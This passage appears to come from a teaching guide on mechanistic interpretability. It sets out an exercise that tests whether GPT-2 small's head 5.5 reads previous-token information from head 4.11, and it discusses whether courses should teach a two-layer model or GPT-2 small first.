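A low score doesn't prove that a path is unused, either. The composition scores in *Talking Heads* do not single out any part of the connection from 4.11 to 5.5. Yet when Wang and colleagues replaced what earlier heads pass to the induction heads' keys with values from a sentence about three unrelated people, 4.11 and 2.2 had the largest effects on the answer. Their method recalculates any MLP between the earlier head and the induction head, so the result doesn't separate the direct path from 4.11 to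 5.5 from the path through the layer-4 MLP.

Students can also mistake an attention stripe for a mechanism. A stripe shows only where a head attends, and the same stripe could come from K-composition, a copied position or a head that always attends 49 positions back. The stripe also doesn't show how the model uses the head's output. On the two-name task, for example, the inhibition heads use the output of heads 5.5 and 6.9 as a signal of where the repeated name first appeared.

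Testing only one part of an explanation can make the whole look more accurate than it is. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested the textbook account of a two-layer model. The account recovered 79 per cent of the induction heads' contribution to the loss when only the keys were tested, 51 per cent for the queries alone and 90 per cent for the values alone, but only 35 per cent when all three were tested together. A student who tested only the keys, which lessons on K-composition emphasise, would be far too confident in the full account.

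*Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up of three learners' first full interpretability project, shows how to follow up an observation with an intervention. The learners trained a two-layer attention-only model to read several facts, each linking two entities by a relation, and answer a question about one of them. The layer-1 queries matched the correct fact's key best in all 8,000 test prompts. The write-up calls even this evidence correlational, so the learners then changed the vectors that identify each fact.

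Copying the correct fact's identifying vector onto a wrong fact made the model uncertain between the two. Corrupting the vector at the correct fact as well made the model choose the wrong one decisively, and the average logit difference moved from −24.46 to 24.49. The first change alone would have made the vector look less important than it is, because the correct fact still had its own copy.

### An exercise on heads 4.11 and 5.5

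This exercise tests whether head 5.5 finds its matches by reading what 4.11 writes. Students should write down a prediction before they run the model, so that they can check their own understanding against the result. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports that some contributors to the original induction-heads paper were asked to predict the result of the combined test, and their guesses were roughly right.

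To make the prediction, students load GPT-2 small with processed weights and record the library version. They calculate the K-composition score and the projection kernel between head 5.5 and each of the 60 heads in layers 0 to 4, with randomly rotated versions of each earlier head as a baseline. They also run the token test with effective embeddings. Then they write down where head 4.11 ranks, whether the pair matches equal tokens, and how far they expect the induction score of head 5.5 to fall without head 4.11.

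Next, they run the model on a block of 50 random tokens, repeated once. Just before layer 5, the residual stream is the sum of the token embedding, the position vector, 60 head outputs, five MLP outputs and the output biases of the attention layers. If $c_j$ is what one of these components wrote at source $j$, it adds the following amount to the attention score of 5.5:

$$s^c_{ij} = \frac{q_i \, (c_j W_K')^T}{\sigma_j \sqrt{64}}$$

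Here $q_i$ is the recorded query, $\sigma_j$ is the recorded LayerNorm scale, and $W_K'$ is the processed key matrix. The amounts from all the components, plus the constant from the key bias, should add up to the score the model computed. If they don't, the student has probably left out a component, mixed up two axes or used unprocessed weights. Chen and colleagues drop the biases from their version of this calculation, but this check only works if they are included.

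The size of a contribution matters less than whether it favours the correct source. For each destination in the second copy, students can calculate a margin:

$$m^c_i = s^c_{i,\,i-49} - \text{average of } s^c_{ij} \text{ over the other sources}$$

The first position is best left out of the average and reported separately, because its residual stream vector is often unusual. If the textbook account is right, head 4.11 should have a large positive margin.

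Students should then repeat the calculation with fresh random tokens in place of the second copy. Head 4.11's margin should fall to about zero, because there is now nothing to match. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison on the two-name task, tracing credit from four induction heads through their queries, keys and values together. Head 0.1 received 13.1 per cent of the credit when a name repeated and 10.3 per cent when none did, while head 4.11's share fell from 2.9 to 0.5 per cent. A component can therefore receive a lot of credit without having much to do with the repetition.

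### Removing one contribution

To remove 4.11 from the keys of 5.5, students subtract $c_j W_K' / \sigma_j$ from each key, where $c_j$ is now the output of 4.11. Everything else stays the same, including the queries and values of 5.5, the other heads in layer 5 and the MLP in layer 4. With $\sigma_j$ fixed, the new score is exactly the old score minus $s^{4.11}_{ij}$. Students can therefore calculate the new attention pattern before running the hook, and a mismatch points to an error in the code. They then run the rest of the model and record its loss on the second copy.

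Wang and colleagues prefer to replace a head's output with its average rather than with zero, because later parts of a model may rely on the average. The choice matters less here because an average vector adds nearly the same amount to the score of every source with a similar $\sigma_j$, and most of that amount cancels in the softmax.

There seems to be no published result for this removal on random tokens. Students will have to interpret whatever they find, and the softmax makes that harder than it looks. Suppose the correct source competes with 99 others, and three previous-token heads each add 4 to its score and nothing to theirs:

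| Heads removed from the key | Lead of the correct source | Attention to the correct source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0.999 |
| One | 8 | 0.97 |
| Two | 4 | 0.36 |
| Three | 0 | 0.01 |

Removing any one of the three heads seems to do almost nothing, although together they produce the whole match. Students should therefore report the change in the score as well as the change in attention. If head 4.11 has a positive margin but removing it barely changes the attention, they should also remove 2.2, 3.7 and the other early previous-token heads, in more than one order.

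These earlier heads do not react to the removal of 4.11 from the key, because nothing in their own inputs has changed. Their contributions were there all along. Heads in later layers can react, however. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three of the main name movers, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. In this exercise, induction heads such as 6.9 and 7.10 could keep the loss low even if 5.5 stopped working. The possible results are:

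| Result of removing 4.11 from the key | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Induction score collapses and loss rises | 5.5 needs the direct path from 4.11, and the predictions depend on 5.5 |
| Induction score collapses but loss barely changes | 5.5 needs the direct path, but other induction heads are enough for the predictions |
| Lead of the correct source shrinks but induction score barely changes | Other components supply enough of the match, and removing more previous-token heads would show which |
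| Neither the lead nor the induction score changes much | 5.5 makes little direct use of 4.11, though the path through the layer-4 MLP may still matter |
| Induction score rises | The direct contribution of 4.11 favours wrong sources, or the code contains a sign or transpose error |

Head 4.7 is a good control because it overlaps strongly with many later heads' keys but has no known role in induction. If removing it from the keys of 5.5 does as much damage as removing 4.11, the experiment gives little evidence about previous-token information in particular. If removing 4.7 does almost no damage, students will see that a strong overlap need not matter.

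Finally, students compare the result with their prediction. A low composition score followed by a collapse would show that the score missed a connection the model uses. A high score followed by no change could be a false positive, but students should remove the other previous-token heads before deciding. These conclusions apply to random tokens. On ordinary text, head 5.5 may use other information to decide where to attend.

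### Which model to teach first

No study seems to have compared the possible teaching orders, so the choice depends on which mistakes a course most wants to prevent.

The best argument for starting with the two-layer model is that students can find their own errors. In the ARENA checkpoint, an attention score splits exactly into its parts without a recorded LayerNorm scale, and a misplaced transpose should make the expected link between heads 0.7 and 1.4 disappear. In GPT-2 small, students could easily miss the same mistake, because correct code gives unclear composition scores too. Small models also suit independent practice. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* provides the weights and a starter notebook for small networks trained on simple tasks, such as counting the distinct symbols in a sequence of ten. Students know exactly what the task requires, so they can concentrate on how the network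 does it.

In the learners' model of entities and relations, the query-key product for the correct fact exceeded the highest product for a wrong fact by more than 100 on average. Learners may come to expect results this clean everywhere. The write-up lists its reliance on a toy model as its main limitation.

Starting with GPT-2 small gives students a reason to care about the circuit. *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines*, a tutorial for beginners, opens its analysis with a sentence that introduces someone called Alex Hart and later repeats "Alex". The model ranks "Hart" fourth as the next token, after several verbs but well ahead of any other name. The tutorial then uses patching to locate the necessary information. Students who begin this way learn early to test whether a component matters, and are less likely to assume that two heads explain everything. But they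 may stop once they have found the heads, as *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* seems to do.

Teaching both models side by side lets students study the differences between them. Students can split the key of head 1.4 in the two-layer model into 14 components, then split the key of head 5.5 in GPT-2 small into 67, plus biases, with a division by $\sigma_j$. When a method works on the two-layer model but fails on GPT-2 small, they can ask whether LayerNorm, the MLPs or the larger number of heads is responsible. This approach suits people who are already comfortable writing code for transformers. Beginners would have to cope with two vocabularies and two treatments of position while still learning what a query is.

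The session plan in arena-in-12-weeks introduces the tools on GPT-2 small and then moves to the checkpoint for induction heads. This is a sensible start, but the plan doesn't return to GPT-2 small. A course with time for only one weight analysis should do it on the checkpoint, where students can tell whether their code is right. A longer course could start with repeated text in GPT-2 small, work through the checkpoint's weights, and then return to GPT-2 small to analyze heads 4.11 and 5.5. Most of the code for splitting the score would carry over, and the main additions would be the recorded LayerNorm scales and the MLP outputs.
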